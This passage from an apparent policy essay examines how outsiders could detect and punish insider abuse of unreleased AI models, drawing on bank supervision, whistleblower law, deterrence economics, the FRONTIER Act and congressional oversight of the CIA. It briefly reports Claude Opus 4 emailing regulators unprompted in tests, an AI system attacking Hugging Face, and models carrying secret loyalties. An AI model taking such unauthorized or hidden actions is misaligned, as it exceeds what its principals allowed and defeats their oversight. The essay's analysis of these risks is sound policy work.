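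METR's role at Anthropic is wider, since it includes checking safety commitments. If Anthropic promised to log every executive's use of its best model, METR could reasonably ask to see the logs. Without that promise, METR would find an executive's abuse of the model only by luck, and ordinary employees rarely see how their chief executive uses it. A company could fix this without a new institution by having the evaluators count unlogged accounts and sample senior people's sessions, and by agreeing not to redact evidence of misconduct.

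Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to the company, and Anthropic can take back any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works out of a research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would fail the independence rules that apply to accountants. Gyges is right about authority, but METR's independence is harder to judge. It took no money and told its readers that the best evidence was missing, an admission that a captured evaluator would probably have left out. However, it has been inside Anthropic only since August.

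### What resident bank examiners caught and missed

Amodei offers bank supervision as the precedent. In the United States, resident examiners from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a Treasury bureau, have worked inside the largest banks for decades. They can demand documents, and their agencies can fine the bank.

Bank supervision does some good. In a 2020 paper in the *Journal of Finance*, the economists Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser compared otherwise similar banks that got different amounts of attention from supervisors. The more closely watched banks made less risky loans and had steadier earnings, and they did not grow more slowly.

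Examiners have a poorer record of finding things that a bank's managers prefer to hide. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on bets that one of its offices had made with the bank's own money. A US Senate subcommittee found that the OCC, which had about 65 examiners at the bank, began to investigate seriously only after journalists had written about the trades. The bank had left the portfolio out of some of its reports. Staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had noticed risks in that office years earlier and planned to examine it, but never did. An AI company's use of its own model for its own profit would pose a similar problem, since it would be a legal activity in one part of the firm that nobody had told the examiners about.

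When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough.

Some of this reluctance comes from working inside the bank. After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out what had gone wrong in its supervision. Beim interviewed staff and found excessive deference to banks. One employee described seeing colleagues captured within weeks of starting the job. In 2012 the New York Fed fired Carmen Segarra, an examiner at Goldman Sachs, after seven months. Segarra said her superiors had pressed her to change her finding that the bank had no proper policy on conflicts of interest, and she later released secret recordings of meetings. The New York Fed denied firing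 her over the finding, and the courts dismissed her lawsuit without deciding whose account was right.

Regulators have since tried to limit capture. The OCC rotates the lead examiners of large banks every few years, and federal law bars senior examiners from working for a bank they oversaw for a year after they leave the agency. OpenAI includes conflict disclosures and cool-off periods in its rules for assessors, which is sensible because evaluators and AI companies hire from the same small group of people.

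Embedded AI evaluators have one advantage over bank examiners: they can publish their findings. An examiner's findings about a particular bank are confidential by law, and the public usually learns of them only after a disaster. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, but it can embarrass the company within a week.

### Employees who speak up

A later review by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency found that its examiners at Wells Fargo knew by 2010 of about 700 employee complaints about people gaming the bank's sales targets. They raised the complaints with a senior executive but didn't pursue the matter. Staff kept opening accounts that customers had not asked for, possibly millions of them, and regulators didn't punish the bank until 2016. Whistleblowers therefore need someone who will act on their reports, and protection in the meantime.

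Whistleblower protection in the United States currently depends heavily on what the employee saw. California's SB 53 protects staff whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act if they reasonably believe that the company is breaking SB 53 or poses a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and update their directors every quarter, leaving out any director accused in the report. Leaving out accused directors is a well-designed response to misuse by leaders, but the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes trading and politics.

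Older laws fill part of the gap. California protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law, and New York protects those who report lawbreaking or substantial dangers to public health or safety. An employee who saw an executive use the model for securities fraud could report it to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, anonymously if a lawyer submits the tip. If the penalties exceed $1 million, the commission pays the whistleblower 10% to 30% of the money. The federal futures regulator has a similar program, which would cover a case like the Polymarket one. An employee who saw an executive plan a lawful campaign against a senator would have no violation to report, and so no clear protection.

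The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would protect people who disclose security vulnerabilities, AI-related violations of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, according to Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully*. Employees would need only a reasonable belief in what they report, so they would be protected even if they were honestly mistaken. An engineer who found a secret loyalty in a model that the army was about to buy would be well covered.

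The bill also limits how long officials can sit on a case:

1. An employee who loses a job, or suffers some other reprisal, complains to the Department of Labor.
2. The department has 180 days to issue a final decision.
3. If it doesn't, the employee can take the case to a federal district court.

Asterisk favors this design because an administration friendly to the company can delay a case but not block it. The department could still weaken the rule by issuing a hasty, badly reasoned decision on day 179, but that would put its position on the record. Employees of public companies already have the same 180-day route for reports of shareholder fraud, so Anthropic's staff would gain it when the company goes public. Both laws protect the employee's job, but neither requires anyone to investigate the disclosure. Even with that protection, a fired employee may have to wait six months without a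 salary.

The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026 fall into a gap in these laws. The company announced on 9 October that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust", according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

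Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared. Both may be true, because a company's secrecy policy can forbid conversations that an evaluator needs to have. Whistleblower laws generally protect reports to government agencies, Congress or the employee's own superiors, but they might not protect a conversation with a nonprofit evaluator, even if the employee had a good reason for it. Legislators could extend that protection to reports made to embedded evaluators. Companies could act without waiting for a new law by promising that any employee may talk to the evaluators about anything. OpenAI's rule for Apollo Research, announced five weeks after the dismissals, instead restricts such conversations.

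A large secret is hard to keep mainly because many people know it, so fear of dismissal matters even if it only makes each person somewhat less likely to speak up. Suppose 100 people know about an abuse and each has a 1% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If a well-publicized dismissal halves each person's willingness, the chance falls to 39%. Real colleagues influence one another, so the true figures could be higher or lower.

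### When agents replace the staff

That number will shrink if AI replaces staff, as Forethought warns. The 20,000 agents in the earlier example of diverted chips would do as much work as a small city, and perhaps three people would know what they were doing. If each of the three had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 3%.

AI agents might report wrongdoing themselves. In tests that Anthropic described in 2025, its Claude Opus 4 model sometimes emailed regulators about apparent fraud after testers had given it the means and told it to act boldly. Few people welcomed this, and for good reason. A model has only part of the relevant information, and the evidence it is given may be forged or part of a test. If a model wrongly reported a crime in one of every 100,000 sessions, a company running ten million sessions a day would generate 100 false accusations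 a day. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models to rule out unauthorized whistleblowing for now.

An authorized channel would be more practical. A company could let its AI agents flag suspicious instructions to a team that includes the embedded evaluators, who would discard mistaken reports and investigate the rest. This could expose a middle manager, but it would do little about a chief executive who can order a helpful-only version of the model and tell it not to flag anything.

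For at least some years, people will still have to run the data centers, approve spending and maintain the logging system. They would know less than today's engineers about what the models were being asked, but one of them might notice 2,000 chips that nobody could account for.

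## Attaching consequences: what disclosure does without the power to act

If the person who can't account for 2,000 chips tells a government office that can only file the report, the executive who took the chips keeps them. Knowing about an abuse stops it only if somebody can then penalize the abuser or take away the means to continue. That would usually be a regulator, but investors, employees and rivals can sometimes do it too. The evidence on when they do is fairly good, because governments have been passing disclosure laws for about a century.

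### When a penalty outweighs the gain

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker described crime as a calculation. Someone tempted to break a rule compares the gain, *G*, with the penalty, *F*, multiplied by *p*, the chance of being caught and having to pay it. The penalty deters when

*p* × *F* > *G*.

Government visibility raises *p*, the probability of detection, but *p* can't go above 1. If the penalty is smaller than the gain, it won't deter someone who weighs the two, even if officials see everything.

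A company might make $1 billion by hiding something that a reporting law requires it to disclose. Even if it were certain to be caught, a $1 million fine, the most California can seek for one violation, would leave it $999 million ahead. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would fine a company up to $10 million for each day it defies a federal order to stop using a model. At the maximum rate, the fine would reach $1 billion after 100 days. If the company thought it had only an even chance of being caught, the expected fine would reach $1 billion after 200 days.

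The table shows how likely punishment must be before each penalty outweighs a $1 billion gain. Orders under the bill could last 135 days, or 225 days with a renewal.

| Penalty | Most it could cost | Chance of punishment needed |
|---|---|---|
| A single fine of $1 million | $1 million | Can't deter |
| $1 million a day for a year | $365 million | Can't deter |
| $10 million a day for 135 days | $1.35 billion | 74% |
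| $10 million a day for 225 days | $2.25 billion | 44% |
| Loss of the gain, plus three times as much again | $4 billion | 25% |

The last row shows the maximum penalty a US court can order when the Securities and Exchange Commission sues an insider trader. Because the penalty is a multiple of the profit, it works as well against a $10 billion abuse as against a $10 million one. The European Union's fines rise with a company's revenue, which tracks the profit from an abuse less closely.

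The daily fine is a weaker deterrent than the table suggests. It starts only when a company disobeys an order, so a company that obeys at once pays nothing and keeps whatever it has already made. Its main use is to end an abuse in progress. A company making $1 billion a year from an abuse earns about $2.7 million a day, so disobeying would still be profitable if the fine were $1 million a day. If the fine were $10 million a day, the company would lose about $7.3 million a day by ignoring the order.

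Unlike a prison sentence, a fine on a company is shared among its shareholders, so it can miss the person responsible. If a chief executive who owns 2% of the shares makes $20 million in a personal account and the company is fined $1 million, the fine costs the executive $20,000.

Real people calculate less carefully than this. In a 2013 review of deterrence research, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of getting caught matters much more than the severity of the punishment. This suggests that visibility, such as a log nobody can switch off, might deter an executive who has never looked up the fine. But most of that research is about police and ordinary offenders, and it may apply less to large companies, whose lawyers will know the penalties.

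### Abusers who expect to be out of reach

Fines and prison sentences come after the event, so they won't deter someone planning to take control of a government, who doesn't expect the courts to have power over them by then.

Suppose a plotter who fails is certain to be punished and one who succeeds never will be. If *s* is the chance of success, *F* the penalty and *G* the gain, the plot is not worth trying when (1 − *s*) × *F* > *s* × *G*. At even odds, the penalty has to be larger than the gain. At a 90% chance of success, it has to be more than nine times the gain, and at 99%, more than 99 times. Courts can't keep raising the penalty to match, because they can take little more than a person's money and freedom.

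Chile's military government, which had seized power in 1973, decreed an amnesty in 1978 that covered most crimes since the coup and shielded its officers for about two decades. A plotter allied with a sitting American president would not even need an amnesty decree, because the president can pardon federal crimes.

A company could also become too useful to punish, even if nobody planned it. In 2013 the US attorney general, Eric Holder, told senators that some banks were so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because criminal charges might damage the economy. He backed away from the remark two months later. An AI company whose models run hospitals, payment systems and part of the army could reasonably expect the government to hesitate in the same way.

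Officials who find a plot early can still defeat it by lowering *s*. Generals who learn that a supplier has planted a secret loyalty in their drones can ground the drones, and the plot fails whatever the penalty. But they can do this only because they control the drones. When a model runs in the company's own data center, someone outside the company needs the authority to cut off the people using it before they complete the plot.

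### Publicity as the penalty

The best-known argument for disclosure comes from Louis Brandeis, a lawyer who later sat on the Supreme Court. In *What Publicity Can Do*, an essay in Harper's Weekly in December 1913, Brandeis wrote that sunlight "is said to be the best of disinfectants". The essay was about investment bankers, who took large commissions for selling bonds and shares to people who didn't know the amount. Brandeis wanted bankers to state the commission in every prospectus and advertisement, and expected investors to avoid securities with excessive ones.

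Brandeis's main condition, which people quote much less often, was that the investors themselves had to see the figure. He thought that merely filing it with officials would be almost as ineffective as a food law that had manufacturers file their ingredients with a government department instead of printing them on the label. The summaries that AI companies send California are quite similar to such filings. Brandeis also didn't rely on publicity for everything. Elsewhere in the same series, he called for a ban on bankers sitting on the boards of companies they did business with.

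If the facts about an AI company's hidden models became public, several groups could react, and some might help the abuser. A rival could work faster to match the model, which would shorten the time insiders had to exploit it. It could also decide that it should trade on its own hidden model.

Investors can sell their shares or vote against directors, but they gain from an abuse that makes the company money. Facebook's shares rose in July 2019 after the press reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, had approved a fine of about $5 billion against the company for breaking its privacy promises. The fine was by far the largest penalty of its kind.

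Employees have more leverage because AI companies compete hard for them. In 2018, after Google's staff learned that the company was helping the Pentagon analyze drone footage, several thousand of them signed a protest letter and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse. But in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for not being consistently candid with it, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within days. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that the dismissal had put at risk. So an AI company's staff can overrule its board, and may well do so on behalf of the chief executive.

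Victims who have a legal claim can sue and demand documents from the other side, a power that most reporting laws don't give officials. People who traded the same shares at the same time as an insider can sue for the insider's profits, and shareholders of a public company can sue over misleading statements. But someone whose senator lost to a cleverly planned campaign has no claim.

Voters have to wait for an election and still remember the story by then. If the abuse was a campaign of persuasion, they were also its targets.

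### What disclosure laws have achieved

The best evidence that disclosure restrains insiders comes from the stock market. Since 1934, US law had required companies listed on stock exchanges to publish accounts. In 1964 Congress required larger companies whose shares traded through dealers rather than on exchanges to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission, publish regular accounts, inform shareholders properly before votes, and report what their insiders owned and traded.

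Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen measured the effect in a 2006 paper in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. They compared the companies that the law affected most with listed companies that it did not affect, adjusting for size and other traits that predict returns. From the time the law was proposed until it took effect, the affected companies' shares returned 11.5 to 22.1 percentage points more. In the weeks around a company's announcement that it had begun to comply, its shares gained about 3.5% more than expected.

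Investors evidently thought that managers who had to report would serve shareholders better. The three economists couldn't tell how much of the gain was money that insiders had stopped taking, though that would be a good result for anyone worried about insiders. But readers had their own money at stake, and a regulator could punish false reports. This is evidence for disclosure backed by enforcement, and it's hard to say how much of the effect would remain without enforcement.

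The Toxics Release Inventory is a purer test of disclosure alone. After a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, Congress required American factories to report each year how much they released of about 300 toxic chemicals, but the law set no limits on those releases. When the first figures came out in 1989, publicly traded companies lost an average of $4.1 million in market value that day, according to the economist James Hamilton. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen later found that the 40 companies whose shares had fallen most cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Reported releases fell by nearly half over about a decade.

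Some of that fall occurred only in the reports. A factory doesn't have to report a chemical if it uses less than a certain amount, and Lori Bennear estimated that up to 40% of the decline reported in Massachusetts could have come from factories dropping below that threshold. Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared companies' reports with the government's own air monitors and found that the monitors didn't detect some of the large reductions companies had reported. A compute report that covered only projects above a certain number of chips would similarly encourage companies to stay below the threshold.

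In their 2007 book *Full Disclosure*, Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared 18 disclosure policies, from nutrition labels to mortgage lending reports. They describe a cycle in which a company publishes information, the people who use it change their behavior, and the company notices and responds. The policies that work reach people when they are already making a decision, and that decision affects something the company already watches, such as its sales.

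Hygiene grades in restaurant windows are the usual example. Los Angeles County introduced them in 1998, and Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie estimated that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20%. In 2019, however, Daniel Ho and colleagues reexamined the data and attributed the improvement largely to a salmonella outbreak that had raised the earlier numbers. So it isn't clear that even a well-designed grade reduced food poisoning.

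Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think mandatory disclosure usually fails. In their 2014 book *More Than You Wanted to Know*, they argue that disclosure works only if legislators ask for the right facts, companies present them clearly, and people read them, understand them and use them well. They argue that legislators keep passing such laws anyway because the laws cost the government little and look like action. People often skip the reading step. When Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked software shoppers online, only one or two in a thousand opened the license agreement.

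Ben-Shahar and Schneider are mostly writing about patients, borrowers and shoppers facing unfamiliar choices. Officials whose job is to read AI companies' reports should do better. But officials can also have too much to read, and Silicon Valley Bank failed with 31 supervisory warnings still open. The point about legislators applies fully, because a quarterly reporting rule is much easier to pass than a law that lets officials stop anything.

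### Reports that the public can't read

AI companies' reports on their internal models are mostly confidential, and exact compute figures and usage logs would have to stay confidential. This secrecy removes nearly everyone from Fung, Graham and Weil's cycle. Investors can't sell over a report they haven't seen, rivals don't know there is anything to catch up with, and voters hear nothing. Employees may know some of the information, but not because of the report.

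The official who receives the report is the only user left. Most of the conditions for disclosure to work hold quite well for that official, who reads such reports for a living and can get expert help to understand them. But an official who dislikes legal conduct that a company has honestly reported has no equivalent to a shopper's option of buying something else. A company that knows this has no reason to change what it does.

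Confidentiality is still useful because companies will tell officials things they would never publish. Officials could keep these disclosures secret but publish their conclusions. For example, a statement that a company couldn't account for 0.2% of its chips would reveal no trade secrets, but it would let investors and staff ask questions. If the company were about to go public, the statement could easily cost it more than a $1 million fine.

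Disclosure only works when there is something improper to reveal. If an executive openly used the model for lawful lobbying, officials would have nothing to announce.

### A power to suspend: the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would combine federal reporting with a power to stop models. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two cosponsors from each party. It grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, according to Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Another House bill, reported that day after OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, would also let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026).

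The FRONTIER Act's duties grow with the size of the company:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report before releasing it and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework, follow it, pay for a yearly audit and register its owners. Every three months, or on another schedule that the department accepts, it must send a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use.
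- A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period, must also hire a verifier with a federal license. The verifier assesses the company at least every six months, and its work must cover internal use.

The incident rule covers insider threats better than the state versions do. It applies to unauthorized copying or alteration of a model's weights even if nobody is hurt, so if an employee took a copy home to trade with, the company would have three days to report it once it had good reason to believe this had happened. The rule would also cover a secret loyalty that an employee planted in a model without permission, but probably not one that the chief executive had approved.

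The verifier would be the strongest source of information. The company must give it unredacted records and access to systems and staff. The verifier sends its report to the department and the company at the same time, so the company can't edit it first.

#### How a suspension would work

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The process has four steps:

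1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too close.
2. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most.
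4. To keep the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.

A model could stay switched off for up to 135 days before the first renewal. The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can overturn it only if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The company can't challenge a provisional order there until the final order is issued, except on constitutional grounds. A Secretary could abuse these strong powers, but has to notify Congress within three days of each order.

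An order can apply to particular people or purposes, which makes it unusually well suited to preventing abuse by insiders. The Secretary could bar a named executive from using a model while letting the company's engineers keep using it. An order also covers later versions of the model and new models that the company trains largely on its outputs, which closes an obvious loophole.

Defying an order costs up to $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who willfully violates one, or directs someone else to, faces up to 10 years in prison. Breaking the reporting rules costs up to $1 million per violation per day. Because the reporting fine accrues daily, it is much heavier than the state fines, though a single violation would have to last almost three years before a company owed $1 billion.

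#### What it wouldn't reach

The bill takes its definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word from the states. So its $10 million daily fine would never apply to the executive who makes $20 million a year by trading on a hidden model's forecasts, or to the one who plans a campaign against a senator. California's law would not cover them either.

The bill makes one useful addition to the states' list of dangerous things a model might do. It includes help with developing or releasing a "cyber weapon" when that help isn't publicly available, even if a human directs the work. This would cover an insider who used an unreleased model to prepare an attack on power stations, whereas it is doubtful that the state definitions would. It still might not cover a chief executive who personally commanded armed drones. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

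The department would have no power to subpoena anyone. An incident report must give only the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, unless the department requires more by regulation. For the very large companies, officials have a fair substitute, since they can order an extra assessment and see the verifier's full report and supporting papers. From the others, they mostly get what the company sends. The Justice Department could demand documents after filing a lawsuit, or through a grand jury if it suspected a crime such as defying an order, but only once someone had found enough evidence to act on.

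Gaps in what officials learn weaken the suspension power, which depends on a finding that danger is imminent. A verifier that discovers such a danger must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary doesn't have to act. If the verifier misses the danger, officials may never learn enough to justify an order. None of the required reports includes an access list, a usage log or a breakdown of compute.

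The department can raise the 10²⁶ threshold for training compute, but it can't lower the threshold to keep up with better algorithms.

The bill would also stop states from imposing new disclosure, audit or incident-reporting requirements on developers related to catastrophic risk, which would displace much of what California, New York and Illinois require. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and sue over violations. New York's new office would probably be unable to require developers to list the people with access to unreleased models, because it could justify that rule only as a measure against catastrophic risk.

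The bill the sponsors introduced also leaves out the whistleblower protections listed on the contents page of the June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Anyone, including an employee, can report an incident to the department in confidence, but the bill would not protect an employee whom the company identified and fired.

LawAI, a legal research group, opposed the June draft but wrote that a similar bill with narrower limits on states and somewhat stronger federal authorities would be an excellent first step. The July bill moved toward both. Its power over internal use goes well beyond anything in the state laws, and adding subpoenas and a short list of who uses each unreleased model would make that power much easier to use. Covering trading and politics would require a different legal trigger, perhaps one based on who has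 exclusive access. Legislators would find that trigger far harder to write because it would let officials interfere with otherwise legal conduct.

#### Its chances

The bill went to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action as of early September. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that one cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee vote that month and new language on keeping models contained. On 16 September Rep. Lori Trahan was still urging House leaders to act, according to the title of her *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). The next day, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

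The FRONTIER Act had not become law by December 2026. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Investigators who already exist

The FTC has subpoena power, which the FRONTIER Act does not provide. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios, and said it had made such demands of people at other AI companies. Anthropic has said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

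An American agency can make AI executives answer questions under oath without any new AI law, while Casar could only write letters asking about similar incidents.

The FTC is using its authority over unfair or deceptive business practices, which limits what it can pursue. If a company falsely told customers that it logged every executive's use of its best model, the agency could call that deception. The securities regulator would handle an executive's private trades, and no agency would have grounds to act against lawful lobbying. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive act. It typically obtains an order and seeks penalties if the company breaks it, as it did with Facebook, which was fined $5 billion for violating a 2012 order. Since a Supreme Court decision in June 2026, the president can also dismiss commissioners at will, so an inquiry may last only as long as the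 White House wants it to.

Subpoenas can also lead companies to disclose less. Much of what the public knows about the summer's incidents came from the companies, and their lawyers will have noticed the subpoenas that followed. Aviation regulators encourage disclosure by reducing the risk of punishment. An American pilot who reports an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA within 10 days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. A similar rule would suit a company that discovered it had left accounts unlogged by mistake. It wouldn't help expose an executive who had created such accounts on purpose, and it should exclude that case as clearly as the pilots' rule excludes crimes.

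The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes, publishes the causes and recommends changes. It can subpoena evidence but can't fine anyone, and companies and agencies adopt about four in five of its recommendations. In 2022 the Department of Homeland Security set up a Cyber Safety Review Board to do the same for major hacks. The new board had no subpoena power because it rested on an executive order rather than a statute.

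The Cyber Safety Review Board did surprisingly well for a while. In 2024 it reported on a break-in at Microsoft in which Chinese hackers had read the email of senior officials, including the Commerce Secretary. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the attack and that its security culture was inadequate. Microsoft, which had cooperated, promised to tie part of its top executives' pay to security, though nobody had fined the company or threatened to. This is a fairly good example of publicity working by itself, but it helped that Microsoft sells security to governments, which read the report, and that the hack was already public and embarrassing. Cooperation was voluntary, so a company with a secret to keep could have declined to take part.

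The department had asked Congress in 2023 to write the board into law and give it limited subpoena power, but Congress had not done so by January 2025, when the incoming administration ended the membership of all the department's advisory committees with a memo. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American phone companies, and never published its findings.

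## Choosing who receives the information: the intelligence committees as a model

The Cyber Safety Review Board worked for the department that set it up, so the department could end its investigation with one memo. Reports on unreleased AI models would be just as vulnerable if they all went to a single executive agency. An administration that wanted a favor from an AI company could leave the reports unread, and nobody else in government would know what they contained.

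Sending the reports to several bodies makes that harder, but the extra bodies may do little. Gibson (2017), in *Multiple Principals and the (Lack of) Intelligence Oversight*, argues that intelligence agencies with more overseers get less effective oversight, because overseers neglect their duties and the agency takes its requests to the most sympathetic one. Suppose a single office has a 50% chance of catching an abuse. Three offices with a 30% chance each would have a combined chance of 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. But if each relies on the others and its own chance falls to 15%, their combined chance is 39%, lower than the single office's.

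Congress has had this problem for decades with the CIA and the other intelligence agencies, which it is supposed to supervise although nearly everything they do is secret.

### How Congress came to watch the CIA

Congress created the CIA in 1947 and two years later exempted it from disclosing its staff, budget and operations, the information legislators normally use to supervise an agency. According to the Senate Historical Office's *The Senate Creates the Select Committee on Intelligence* (2026), two small Senate subcommittees then oversaw the CIA. They met rarely, usually with only the chair and the agency's director in the room, and kept no records.

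Senator Mike Mansfield proposed a permanent joint committee of the House and Senate in 1953. A version with 35 cosponsors reached a Senate vote in 1956 and lost 59 to 27, with ten of the cosponsors voting against it. President Eisenhower opposed the bill, as did the senior senators who ran the existing subcommittees. Their privileged access had given them a reason to keep their colleagues out. Barry Goldwater, another opponent of reform, later wrote privately that the less senators knew about the CIA, the better off the country was.

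In 1974 Congress learned how little the CIA had told it about operations in Chile and Southeast Asia, and it passed the Hughes-Ryan amendment. The amendment barred the CIA from spending money on a *covert action*, an operation abroad that hides the American government's role, unless the president found it important to national security and reported it to Congress. The president's decision became known as a *finding*, and it made it much harder for presidents to claim later that they hadn't known about an operation.

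That December the New York Times reported that the CIA had been spying on civil rights and antiwar activists at home, which its charter forbade. A month later the Senate set up an investigating committee under Frank Church. The committee hired 150 staff, interviewed 800 people and went through more than 100,000 documents, according to *Church Committee Created*, a Senate history page. Among other things, it found that three telegraph companies had secretly given the government copies of international telegrams for about 30 years. Neither the companies nor the agency that received the copies had any reason to tell Congress.

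The reforms that followed included President Ford's ban on political assassinations and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, according to the Levin Center's *Frank Church and the Church Committee* (2021). The act requires agencies to get a special court's approval for most foreign intelligence wiretapping inside the United States.

The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in May 1976, and the House did the same in 1977. The Senate limited service on its committee to eight years so that members would not become, in Senator Abraham Ribicoff's words, "apologists for the intelligence apparatus". In *National security intelligence in a democratic framework*, Johnson describes the members of both committees as surrogates who monitor intelligence for the whole Congress.

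Under the Hughes-Ryan Amendment, as many as eight committees received reports on covert action, a system the Senate Intelligence Committee considered burdensome. The Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980 cut the number to two but entitled those two to much more information. Agencies had to keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones still being planned, and report failures and illegal acts.

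The 1980 act also created a large exception. That April, President Carter had sent troops on a failed mission to rescue American hostages in Iran without telling the committees first. The Senate committee's chairman, Birch Bayh, worried that presidents would keep doing this, and suggested that they tell a smaller group "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know". Congress therefore allowed a president to limit notice of the most sensitive operations to eight leaders, now known as the Gang of Eight: the top Democrat and Republican on each intelligence committee and in each chamber.

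### Iran-Contra and the rules that followed

Within five years the White House was evading the new law. In November 1982 Newsweek had exposed the CIA's support for the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. The House committee's chairman, Edward Boland, then won approval of an amendment restricting the contras' funding, according to the Levin Center's *Iran Contra Affair* (2022). In 1984 Congress barred intelligence agencies from spending anything on the contras.

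The CIA lost its money, so staff of the National Security Council, who advise the president, raised millions from Saudi Arabia and private donors. Oliver North, a Marine officer, led the effort. Newspapers reported on his work in the summer of 1985. Lee Hamilton, who by then chaired the House committee, asked the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, whether the reports were true. McFarlane denied them, Hamilton took McFarlane's word, and the committee dropped the matter.

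The administration was also secretly selling weapons to Iran, partly to free American hostages in Lebanon. The reference article *Iran-Contra Affair* describes three findings. President Reagan gave the first orally. The CIA's lawyer wrote the second to cover a shipment that had already gone out, and McFarlane's successor, John Poindexter, admitted destroying it. Reagan signed the third in January 1986, instructing the CIA director to "refrain from reporting this Finding to the Congress" (Los Angeles Times, 1987). The committees learned of the sales that November, after a Lebanese magazine published the story. Congressional investigators concluded that at least $3.8 million of the $16.1 million profit from the sales went to the contras, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Puts Ultimate Iran Blame on Reagan*.

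Congress was entitled to know all of this, but it had no way of its own to discover that officials were withholding it. Cutting the budget restrained the CIA only until the White House found money that Congress didn't control, and AI companies always have such money.

In 1987 a joint investigation with subpoena power and almost 100 staff made most of the story public within the year. But North and Poindexter testified in exchange for limited immunity, and appeals courts later overturned their convictions because that testimony might have influenced the trials. President George H. W. Bush pardoned six other people in 1992.

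Congress rewrote the rules in 1991 and has tightened them since. The table compares what officials did in 1985 and 1986 with current law, as set out in the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*.

| What officials did | Rule now |
|---|---|
| Relied on an oral finding | A finding must be in writing. In an emergency, officials record the decision at once and write the finding within 48 hours |
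| Wrote a finding after the shipment | Except in such an emergency, a finding can't approve an action that has already happened |
| Ran the operation from the White House | The finding must name every government body with a significant role |
| Used Israel, Saudi Arabia and private donors | The finding must state whether any third party will pay for or help carry out the action |
| Spent the profits on a different operation | The president must tell the committees in writing about significant changes, and intelligence agencies can spend outside money only on activities they have reported |

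### What the committees can demand

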